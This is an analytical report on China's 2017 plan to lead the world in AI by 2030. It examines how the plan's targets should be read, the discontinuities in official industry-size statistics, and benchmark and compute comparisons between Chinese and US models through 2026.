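# China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030: what it requires and how far China has come

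## What the plan requires by 2030 and how to test it

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which covers research, industry, education, public services, defense and law. By 2030 China should be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version. By then, China's core AI industry should also exceed RMB 1 trillion (about $148 billion at the 2017 exchange rate), and the wider group of industries driven by AI should exceed RMB 10 trillion.

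The Chinese original, China's State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), opens by assessing the country's position. Officials wrote that China ranked second globally in scientific papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. They also conceded that it lacked major original results, trailed developed countries by a wide margin in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and had far too little top AI talent to meet demand. Anyone judging the goal now can start with these gaps, which the government itself set out to close.

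### The three steps

The plan divides the years to 2030 into three steps, each with two industry targets and a technological standard.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technology and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | above RMB 150 billion | above RMB 1 trillion | in step with the world's advanced level |
| 2025 | above RMB 400 billion | above RMB 5 trillion | some technologies and applications world-leading |
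| 2030 | above RMB 1 trillion | above RMB 10 trillion | world-leading overall; primary AI innovation center |

The 2030 target for the core AI industry is about 66 times the industry's estimated size in 2017. The State Council gave no figure for that year, so this comparison uses an iiMedia Research estimate of 15.2 billion yuan, cited in Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017). The targets look more like round numbers than forecasts. The target for related industries is just under seven times the core target for 2020, 12.5 times for 2025 and ten times for 2030, and the plan does not explain why the ratio rises and then falls.

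### Five tests for 2030

China could keep some of the promises in the 2030 step and miss others, so it helps to separate them:

1. The core AI industry exceeds RMB 1 trillion.
2. Related industries exceed RMB 10 trillion.
3. China's AI theory, technology and applications reach a world-leading level overall.
4. China is the world's primary AI innovation center, with AI in wide use across the economy, public administration and defense.
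5. China has more comprehensive AI laws, regulations and ethical norms.

Only the industry targets are numerical, and testing them requires deciding what to count. The State Council set targets for the industry's "scale" (规模) without specifying revenue, output or value added. Its English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), translates the word as "total output value". The choice matters because revenue can be several times value added. Measuring related industries also requires deciding how much of their business to attribute to AI. If a car factory installs machine vision, an analyst could count the cameras, the software or every car the factory makes.

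Deciding whether China's AI technology leads the world requires judgment, though benchmarks, chip performance and research rankings all provide evidence. The Chinese sentence includes the word 总体 ("overall"), which DigiChina's translation omits. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, an entry in a legal database, uses the phrase "generally be world-leading". China therefore doesn't need to lead in every field, but leading in only a few, which would have met the 2025 goal, is not enough for 2030.

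Any test also has to specify which technologies to examine. For 2030, the State Council named brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) observes that Chinese leaders in 2017 thought of AI mainly as a set of specific applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. A test limited to the 2017 list would leave out most of what now counts as frontier AI. The plan allows for adjustment to new technical trends, which is a good reason to test the technologies that matter in 2030.

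Judgment is also needed to decide whether China is the primary innovation center, and that judgment must consider both the invention and the use of AI. Adoption figures alone may be misleading. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, argues that growth in output per worker in each industry would be a better measure than the spread of AI tools.

The legal test is the easiest to pass because it only requires China to improve on its earlier rules. The State Council wanted a first set of AI laws and norms by 2025 and "more comprehensive" ones by 2030, but it did not ask for a single AI statute. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) reports that China issued ethical norms in 2021. Singer and Sheehan describe binding rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023) and generative AI (2023). They found many provisions in the first two sets too vague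 to enforce, such as a duty to spread "positive energy". On a plain reading, China has probably already met this test, regardless of the quality of the rules.

### "Primary", "premier" or "a major" center

In Chinese, the headline goal is 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Its meaning depends on 主要 (*zhuyao*), which can mean "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles and seldom marks plurals on nouns, so the phrase alone could mean either "the main center" or "a major center".

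The rest of the plan does not settle whether 主要 means "the main" center or "a major" one. In the 2025 step, the State Council called AI the "main [主要] driving force" of industrial upgrading, which suggests one force ahead of all others. In the opening section, it wrote of 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. The second phrase is grammatically closer to the wording of the 2030 goal. But the 2030 step also has China "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", which is hard to read as a wish to be one center among many.

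Translations of the goal vary in strength. The OECD policy database's entry, *National New Generation AI Plan*, uses "primary", as DigiChina does. *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), published by the state broadcaster CGTN, uses "premier". *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a commentary by DigiChina's translators, uses both words. Softer versions are at least as common among Chinese writers and institutions. Caixin Global reported "a major center", Ren has "one of the major AI innovation centers in the world", and China's State Council announced only "a global innovation center". Xinhua's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) contains both "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center". These versions are weak evidence of what the drafters meant, because a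 government may have reasons to sound modest in English, but they show that the strong reading is not the only official one.

Whether China has met the goal depends on whether the goal is to be a major AI center or the primary one. China is arguably a major center already. Singer and Sheehan place its models at the global frontier from early 2025, when the company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a Caixin commentary, Chen (2026) counted Chinese developers behind seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models in March 2026, second only to the United States. To be the primary center, China would have to pass the United States. That is the more useful test, because China's status as a major center is hardly in doubt.

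### How a Chinese plan works

The AIDP is a notice to provincial governments, ministries and agencies, and it has no overall budget. The State Council told them to make full use of existing funds and facilities, with public money as a guide and the market in the dominant role. It ordered annual and mid-term evaluations and placed an implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. But it did not assign anyone to judge in 2030 whether China has reached the goal, and it gave no measure of success other than the industry figures.

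MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) contrasts the AIDP with China's high-speed rail network, which central officials designed and state-owned companies largely built, at a cost of around $360 billion over a decade. In AI, most of the initiative comes from private companies, and the article calls the AIDP a "wish list". The plan's section on tasks runs to more than 6,700 words in English and names hundreds of things the government would like to see, from maritime robots to smart fisheries. A mayor who wants promotion picks some of them and pursues them with whatever tools are available. One development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered research subsidies of 5 million yuan to each company that moved in. A police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people on camera.

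Ministries turn the plan into narrower programs. In December 2017 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a three-year action plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*, with metrics for progress up to 2020. Cheng (2025) found that local governments steer AI firms toward central goals more through financial support than through coercive commands. That money has since become tighter, and RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* describes a shift after about 2021–2022 from direct spending toward investment funds, directed credit and procurement mandates, which spread the cost across companies and institutions.

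Companies often act before anyone requires them to. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government had finished its latest five-year plan, because compatibility with domestic hardware had become, in practice, a requirement for large public contracts.

MacroPolo's article also forecasts that the wish-list method should suit the economic targets, because subsidies and public contracts can speed up the sale of technology that already works. But fundamental breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict, and more funding does not guarantee them.

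### How far the plan caused the growth

Analysts disagree about how much of China's later progress the AIDP explains. Singer and Sheehan call it a "catalyzing force". They say it redirected an existing system of government venture capital toward AI, including in inland regions that private investors had passed over. That system dated from 2005, and officials set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. They also report that Chinese startups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. That jump is weaker evidence for the plan's effect than it looks, because more than half of 2017 had passed when the State Council released the plan on 20 July.

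Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, concludes that the State Council raised existing local initiatives to the national level, and that China's AI industry owes its growth largely to profit-seeking entrepreneurs. In 2015 and 2016, before the AIDP, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans. All 14 issued more after July 2017, and many of the new plans continued or lightly revised the old ones under a label that could now attract central government funding. Triolo and Webster, two of the AIDP's translators, thought in 2017 that Chinese companies would be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, with or without a government plan.

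Zeng's chronology is convincing, but it does not show that the plan had no effect. A province that already had an AI program could still spend more on it once the State Council had made AI a route to promotion. Policy has also changed direction since 2017. Singer and Sheehan trace a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, and then a loosening after ChatGPT revealed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. Policy has since become more substantial. In the RAND study *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) judge that China's current support for research, talent and computing will likely accelerate its progress. Their judgment concerns the policy tools in use in 2025, most of which are newer than the AIDP. If China reaches a target, that alone would therefore be weak evidence that the 2017 plan worked.

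### Whether the goal still stands

The State Council does not appear to have withdrawn the AIDP. China Justice Observer lists it as valid, and Xinhua repeated the 2030 goal in April 2024. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is a better guide to current priorities and covers the years up to the deadline. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, does not set an RMB target for the AI industry or mention becoming the world's primary AI innovation center in its main objectives, table of indicators or chapters on AI and digital technology. The nearest equivalent is the aim of "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology. The plan also aims to raise the share of GDP from the core digital industries as a whole from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030.

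Chen finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers are doing so well. Contributors to DigiChina's forum had a different impression. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one, and Triolo called AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". Johanna Costigan noted that the planners are restrained about artificial general intelligence, treating it as something to explore.

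These readings are compatible. AI takes up far more of the new plan than of the old one, but most of that text is about using AI, under the AI Plus program of August 2025, and about securing domestic chips, computing capacity and data. The planners say much less about where China should rank. The old industry target has reappeared outside the plan, in a projection of RMB 10 trillion from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency.

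## Checking the industry-size targets

By the official count, China's core AI industry passed the 2030 target of RMB 1 trillion five years early. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, said in March 2026 that the industry had exceeded RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). A ministry director was still using that figure at a Beijing conference in December 2026. By then the number of AI companies had risen from about 6,200 to 6,600, as Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported.

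The number came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. The People's Daily published it in mid-December 2025 as CAICT's preliminary estimate, and CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) presents it as the institute's own calculation. MIIT was more cautious at first, saying at its annual work conference on 26 December only that the industry had exceeded 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). In January a vice minister said that it was "expected to exceed" 1.2 trillion, as China Daily (2026) reported, and by March the minister was saying that it had done so.

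### Two breaks in the series

The industry's growth rate is harder to determine because the published figures do not form one series. They come from MIIT, CAICT, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which is another institute under MIIT, and the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies. The last column of the table shows the previous year's industry size implied by each published growth rate. In a continuous series, it would match the figure given for that year.

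| Year | Core AI industry (RMB billion) | Compiler | Published growth | Implied figure for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 | MIIT | none given | none |
| 2020 | 303 | CAICT | 15.1% | 263 |
| 2022 | 508 | CAICT | 18% | 431 |
| 2023 | 578 | Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies, probably using CAICT data | 13.9% | 508 |
| 2024 | above 700 | CCID | above 20% | not calculable |
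| 2024 | 908 | CAICT | 24% | 732 |
| 2025 | about 1,275 | CAICT | 40% | about 910 |

The first break in the figures is between 2019 and 2020. In September 2020, an MIIT vice minister put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). Four months later, Xinhua reported CAICT's figure of 303.1 billion for 2020. Growth of 15 percent cannot account for that increase, so CAICT must have counted many more businesses, or more of their sales. Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021) reported a similar estimate for 2020 from the association, 325.1 billion.

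MIIT seems to have measured growth across this break. In February 2023 Global Times reported the ministry's claim that the sector had grown by 700 percent between 2019 and 2022. Starting from 51 billion, that growth gives 408 billion, which fits the total of more than 400 billion in Xinhua's *China's AI application witnesses faster integration with real economy* (2022). CAICT's figures, by contrast, imply that the industry roughly doubled over those three years.

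The 2017 plan's targets were probably meant for a narrow count of the industry. On CAICT's count, the industry had already passed the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan in 2019, but on MIIT's count of 51 billion, it still had to triple within a year. If the 51 billion had grown at the rates implied by the later figures, it would have reached only about 195 billion in 2025, less than half the plan's target for that year. This rough estimate is probably too low, since large language models and other fast-growing businesses would make up a larger share of a narrow count. Still, much of China's lead over the plan's schedule comes from using the wider count.

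The second break falls between 2023 and 2024. A report published in June 2024 put the core industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023, up 13.9 percent. Global Times' *China boasts 4,400 AI firms as sector leads industrial transformation* (2024) credits the number to the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies. Dividing 578.4 by 1.139 gives 508 billion, which matches the 2022 estimate that Xinhua's *Burgeoning AI industry adds new impetus to Chinese economy* (2023) attributes to CAICT. The institute therefore very probably took its figure from CAICT or extended CAICT's series. An MIIT vice minister gave a rounder figure of 500 billion in July 2023, according to Ma (2023).

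CAICT then announced 24 percent growth for 2024, to about 908 billion yuan, which implies about 732 billion for 2023. That is 27 percent more than the 578 billion published for 2023 a year earlier. CAICT probably compiled both 2023 figures, given the match with its figure for 2022, and either revised its estimate or widened its definition. Otherwise, the two figures come from different counts. In either case, 578 billion and 908 billion are not comparable, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

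*中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望* (邵 2026), a Japanese-language survey of the sector, joins the figures anyway. Its chart of the core industry relies mainly on CAICT, and growth rates calculated from one year's figure to the next make 2023 the fastest year. But the growth rate published at the time for 2023 was 13.9 percent, lower than the rate for 2022.

### Cross-checks from CCID and local governments

CCID counted more than 700 billion yuan for 2024, according to Global Times' *What does China’s $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025). That is at least 21 percent above the old figure for 2023, so CCID seems to have continued the older, narrower series. The China Internet Network Information Center repeated the number in July 2025, according to People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *China’s AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). About two months later, CAICT published its total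 of more than 900 billion yuan for the same year. By January 2026, CCID's own think tank had switched to the higher figure, which it credited to MIIT and dated to September 2025.

Beijing's figures support the lower count. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the city's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and says this is half the national total, which implies a total of about 700 billion. If the total were CAICT's 908 billion, Beijing's share would be about 39 percent.

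Other local figures are too large to be consistent with even CAICT's total. Shanghai's AI industry exceeded 550 billion yuan in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). AI companies in Zhejiang province had operating income of 388.7 billion yuan in 2021, according to China Daily's *2022 Zhejiang Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Report released* (2022). If Beijing and Zhejiang only held their earlier levels, these three places would total about 1.29 trillion yuan in 2025, more than CAICT's figure for the whole country, even without counting Guangdong, where Shenzhen is.

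The local totals probably include business that CAICT leaves out. Zhejiang's figure covers all the income of its AI companies, including any from non-AI products, and Shanghai does not call its figure "core". The local totals are therefore poor evidence that the national total is too low. But local officials have a reason to overcount, since the plan made success in AI a way to earn promotion, and a national total built from their reports would include any overcounting.

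### What the 1.2 trillion contains

CAICT divides the industry into three layers. TechNode reported CAICT's 2024 revenue figures for each layer in yuan, and China Daily reported its growth rates for 2025. Applying the growth rates to the 2024 revenue gives the size of each layer in 2025.

| Layer | 2024 (RMB billion) | Growth in 2025 | 2025 (RMB billion) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
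| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | 691 | 34% |
| Infrastructure | 309.9 | 59% | 493 | 50% |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | 91 | 16% |
| Total | 907.9 | 40% | 1,275 | 100% |

The sum agrees with the 40 percent growth CAICT announced, and the shares are within a percentage point of those it published. The figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore belong to one series, though earlier figures may not.

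Applications are the largest layer and the hardest to define. CAICT attributed their growth in 2024 to AI-powered smartphones, computers and connected cars. People would mostly buy these expensive products even without AI, so counting their full price greatly increases the total. MIIT said shipments of intelligent devices, including AI phones and computers, exceeded 100 million in the first half of 2026. At an assumed average price of 3,000 yuan, those devices would be worth 300 billion yuan, more than two-fifths of the value of the whole application layer for 2025.

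Half of the growth in 2025 came from infrastructure, which an official standards guide, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), describes as computing power, algorithms and data. This growth reflects investment at least as much as demand from end users, and it could slow if companies stop building data centers.

The models themselves bring in little money. On CAICT's figures, the layer that includes them earned about 91 billion yuan (roughly $13 billion) in 2025. That is probably more than the American developer Anthropic earned that year, since its third-quarter revenue was only $1.4 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen to $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). A fair comparison for 2026 has to wait for CAICT's figures. CAICT's layer also covers software frameworks, which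 may be why it is larger than the market for large models alone. CCID Think Tank (2025) cites an estimate of 16.5 billion yuan for that market in 2024, about half of CAICT's figure for the layer that year.

A stricter count would have to remove about 275 billion yuan from the 2025 total, or 40 percent of the application layer, to bring it down to the 1 trillion target. Without any applications, the industry would come to about 584 billion and would need to grow by a little over 11 percent a year to reach 1 trillion in 2030. CCID's count for 2024 would need to grow by only about 6 percent a year. At CAICT's growth rate of 40 percent, CCID's count would have reached about 980 billion in 2025, just under the target.

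On every count that MIIT or its institutes have used since 2020, China has either already met the core target or is very likely to meet it by 2030. The only official count that casts doubt on this is the 51 billion for 2019. It implies roughly 195 billion for 2025, and the industry would have to grow by almost 39 percent a year from there to meet the target by 2030.

### Why the figure is not a share of GDP

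China's GDP in 2025 was 140.2 trillion yuan, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). The core AI industry's revenue equals 0.9 percent of that, but this ratio means little because CAICT adds up revenue, while GDP adds up value added. Value added is revenue minus the cost of goods and services bought from other companies. Suppose a chip maker sells chips for 40 yuan to a server company, which sells the finished server for 100 yuan. Their total revenue is 140 yuan, but together they add at most 100 yuan to GDP. The AI industry has many such chains, because chips go into servers, cloud companies rent out the servers, and model developers sell services that run on them.

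AI revenue can be roughly converted to value added by using the ratio between the two for digital industries. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts value added at 14.1 trillion yuan for 2024. CCID's figures imply digital-industry revenue of about 34.8 trillion yuan in 2025, about two and a half times as much, though the years differ and the definitions may too. If the same ratio holds for AI, the core industry's value added is about 500 billion yuan, or 0.4 percent of GDP. News reports sometimes confuse the two measures. Xinhua called CAICT's figure of 508 billion yuan for 2022 "core industrial added value", although it fits a series that other reports describe as the industry's scale.

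### One institute, several industries

In April 2026 CCID published a much larger figure, putting "AI core sector" revenue at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, up from 2.0 trillion in 2023 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*). That is nearly four times CAICT's total for 2025. CCID's growth rate implies about 3.1 trillion for 2024, more than four times what CCID had announced for that year. The new figure covers the "core industries for smart economy", which evidently include much more of the digital sector than the narrower count, though both use the word "core".

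Forecasts show the same spread. *China AI industry to see scale reach over $240b* (Fan, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the affiliated market research firm CCID Consulting expected China's AI industry to reach 1.73 trillion yuan by 2035. CCID's forecast for the smart economy in the same year is 29.6 trillion yuan, 17 times as much. Better prospects for AI cannot explain a gap of that size. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) gives the broadest figure, a "market size" of around 14.4 trillion yuan, alongside 578.4 billion for the core industry. The larger number appears in a sentence about companies' use of generative AI.

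CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards that may soon end some of the confusion. One defines the AI sector and the other identifies AI companies, so that statisticians and policymakers can work from the same rules. China declared the 2030 target met while the rules for measuring the industry were still being settled. If the new standards are narrower than CAICT's current practice, the total could fall without any change in actual business. A wider definition would create a third break in the series.

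### Related industries

The government does not appear to have published a figure for the size of AI-related industries in 2025, so it is unclear whether China met the interim target of RMB 5 trillion.

On 6 March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, projected that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the 2026–2030 planning period, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, repeated the projection at a forum later that month, according to TEDA, a development zone in Tianjin. Neither report includes a starting value or a list of industries. The number is the same as in the 2017 plan, so it may be the old target restated rather than a forecast built from data.

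At the same press conference, Zheng gave another 10 trillion figure that is easy to mistake for this one. It covers six emerging pillar industries: integrated circuits, aerospace, biomedicine, the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), new types of energy storage, and intelligent robots. Together they approached 6 trillion yuan in 2025 and should exceed 10 trillion in 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10t yuan in 2030* (2026). Chips and robots would belong in most counts of AI-related industry, but much of biomedicine and aerospace would not.

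CCID's smart-economy count comes closest to measuring related industries. Its 2025 figure of 4.77 trillion yuan fell just short of that year's 5 trillion target. The count would need to grow by 16 percent a year to pass 10 trillion in 2030, and CCID expects it to reach 12.6 trillion. Adding CAICT's core industry would lift the 2025 figure above 5 trillion, but would almost certainly count many sales twice.

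Officials could also reach 10 trillion yuan by counting more industries as AI-related. China Daily's report on CAICT's figures lists the manufacture of integrated circuits and of smart equipment for cars among "AI-related sectors". Counting all chips and car electronics, including those unrelated to AI, would raise the total quickly. Adding the output of every factory that uses AI would raise it further, since more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers already use it. The core digital industries as a whole had value added of 14.1 trillion yuan in 2024, so calling all of them AI-related would meet the 2030 target at once. Testing the projection would require the NDRC to name the industries, say what share of their sales it attributes to AI, and publish a figure for 2025 on the same basis.

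## Checking whether China's AI technology leads the world

The size of an industry is a poor measure of the quality of its technology, for which the State Council set a separate standard of being world-leading overall by 2030. At the end of 2026, China did not meet that standard. Estimates from that year put China's best models one to eight months behind the best American ones, and China has far less computing capacity than the United States for training and running models. China does lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

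### Why measures of the gap disagree

Analysts compare countries' best models by score, rank or time. A lag in months is usually the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's current best.

Scores are the easiest to misread, because models of unequal ability get similar scores on a test that is too easy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other American models on nine benchmarks, including these six.

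| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software repair | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (private) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
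| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). The odds of success are therefore e^(θ−δ), and the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4's on any task. If V4 solves 96 percent of an easy test, the formula predicts 99.7 percent for GPT-5.5, a gap of less than four points. If V4 solves 44 percent of a hard test, it predicts 91 percent, a gap of 47 points. Real scores fit the formula only loosely, but the table also shows small gaps on easy tests and large gaps on hard ones.

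Percentage gaps are even less reliable when a scale has no natural zero. V4's combined score is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 20 percent without changing any of the odds.

Delays are easier to interpret, but a delay can shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the follower is no closer in ability. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would take almost seven months to gain the eight points that separated the best open-weight models from the best closed ones in early 2026. But Epoch AI measured an average delay of only four months, which suggests that the best score was rising faster than usual.

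Public comparisons cannot include models that developers keep private. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), points out that Anthropic's employees had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. If American developers hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese developers do, public tests understate the American lead.

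### The gap during 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports the figure from Stanford University's AI Index. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) gives its rankings of Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July.

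| 2026 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Bloomberg Intelligence, score gap | about 15% |
| March | Stanford AI Index, score gap | 2.7% |
| April | CAISI, delay of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| May | Bloomberg Intelligence, score gap | about 9% |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence, score gap | 6% |
| July | Artificial Analysis, rank of Kimi K3 | third |
| July | scaling01, delay of Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months or 4.4–5.3 months, depending on the index |
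| Mid-September | Artificial Analysis, rank of Kimi K3 | ninth |
| After DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September) | Bloomberg Intelligence, score gap | about 3% |

Kimi K3 fell six places in two months because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models. The 3 percent gap is probably out of date for the same reason, since China Daily reported it on 9 October, before several major American releases. In November the top three models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, all American, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

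The two delays for Kimi K3 come from applying the same method to different indexes. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The model was less than two months behind on that index. Epoch AI's index covers a different mix of tests and adjusts for their difficulty. scaling01 used preliminary results to calculate a delay of about five months on that index. In advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

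Cybersecurity tests also showed a clear gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these results do not show what ordinary users can get from them.

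The developer's choice of tests also affects the comparison. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its own tests in advance, found V4 closest to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but its private tests are harder to train for than public ones.

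Some observers put the gap lower. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it was two to three months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His claim is fair for coding, but the 2017 goal is to lead overall, so broad tests deserve more weight. They suggest that Chinese models trailed by roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. This is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, when the gap was never less than four months.

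### Open-weight models

China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3 was by far the largest such model when it came out, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In the British and American cyber tests, it overtook another Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which had been the strongest open-weight model until then. China was also ahead in Epoch AI's data for 2025, where Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140 in August. The lead doesn't depend on one company, as CAISI (2025) noted when it tested an earlier Kimi model.

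China leads in open models partly because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, contrasts American spending on compute-intensive frontier models with China's emphasis on open development and rapid deployment. Open development also suits a country short of chips, because other companies can run a published model on their own hardware, so its developer needs fewer chips to reach the same number of users.

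### The dispute over copying

American officials say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. One official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

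At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry practice. Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

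Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which leave little doubt that distillation is widespread. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. But such cases don't show how much of China's progress came from distillation. Better evidence may come from American companies' recent efforts to prevent it. Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

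Imitation alone can't easily explain how Kimi K3 beat every American model in a ranking of web page design and matched the best of them at writing efficient code for AI chips. Distillation probably sped up China's progress, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. It is less useful for taking the lead, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original innovation.

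### Chips and computing capacity

China is much further behind in computing capacity than in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centers, at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that this is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which would still be only 12 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

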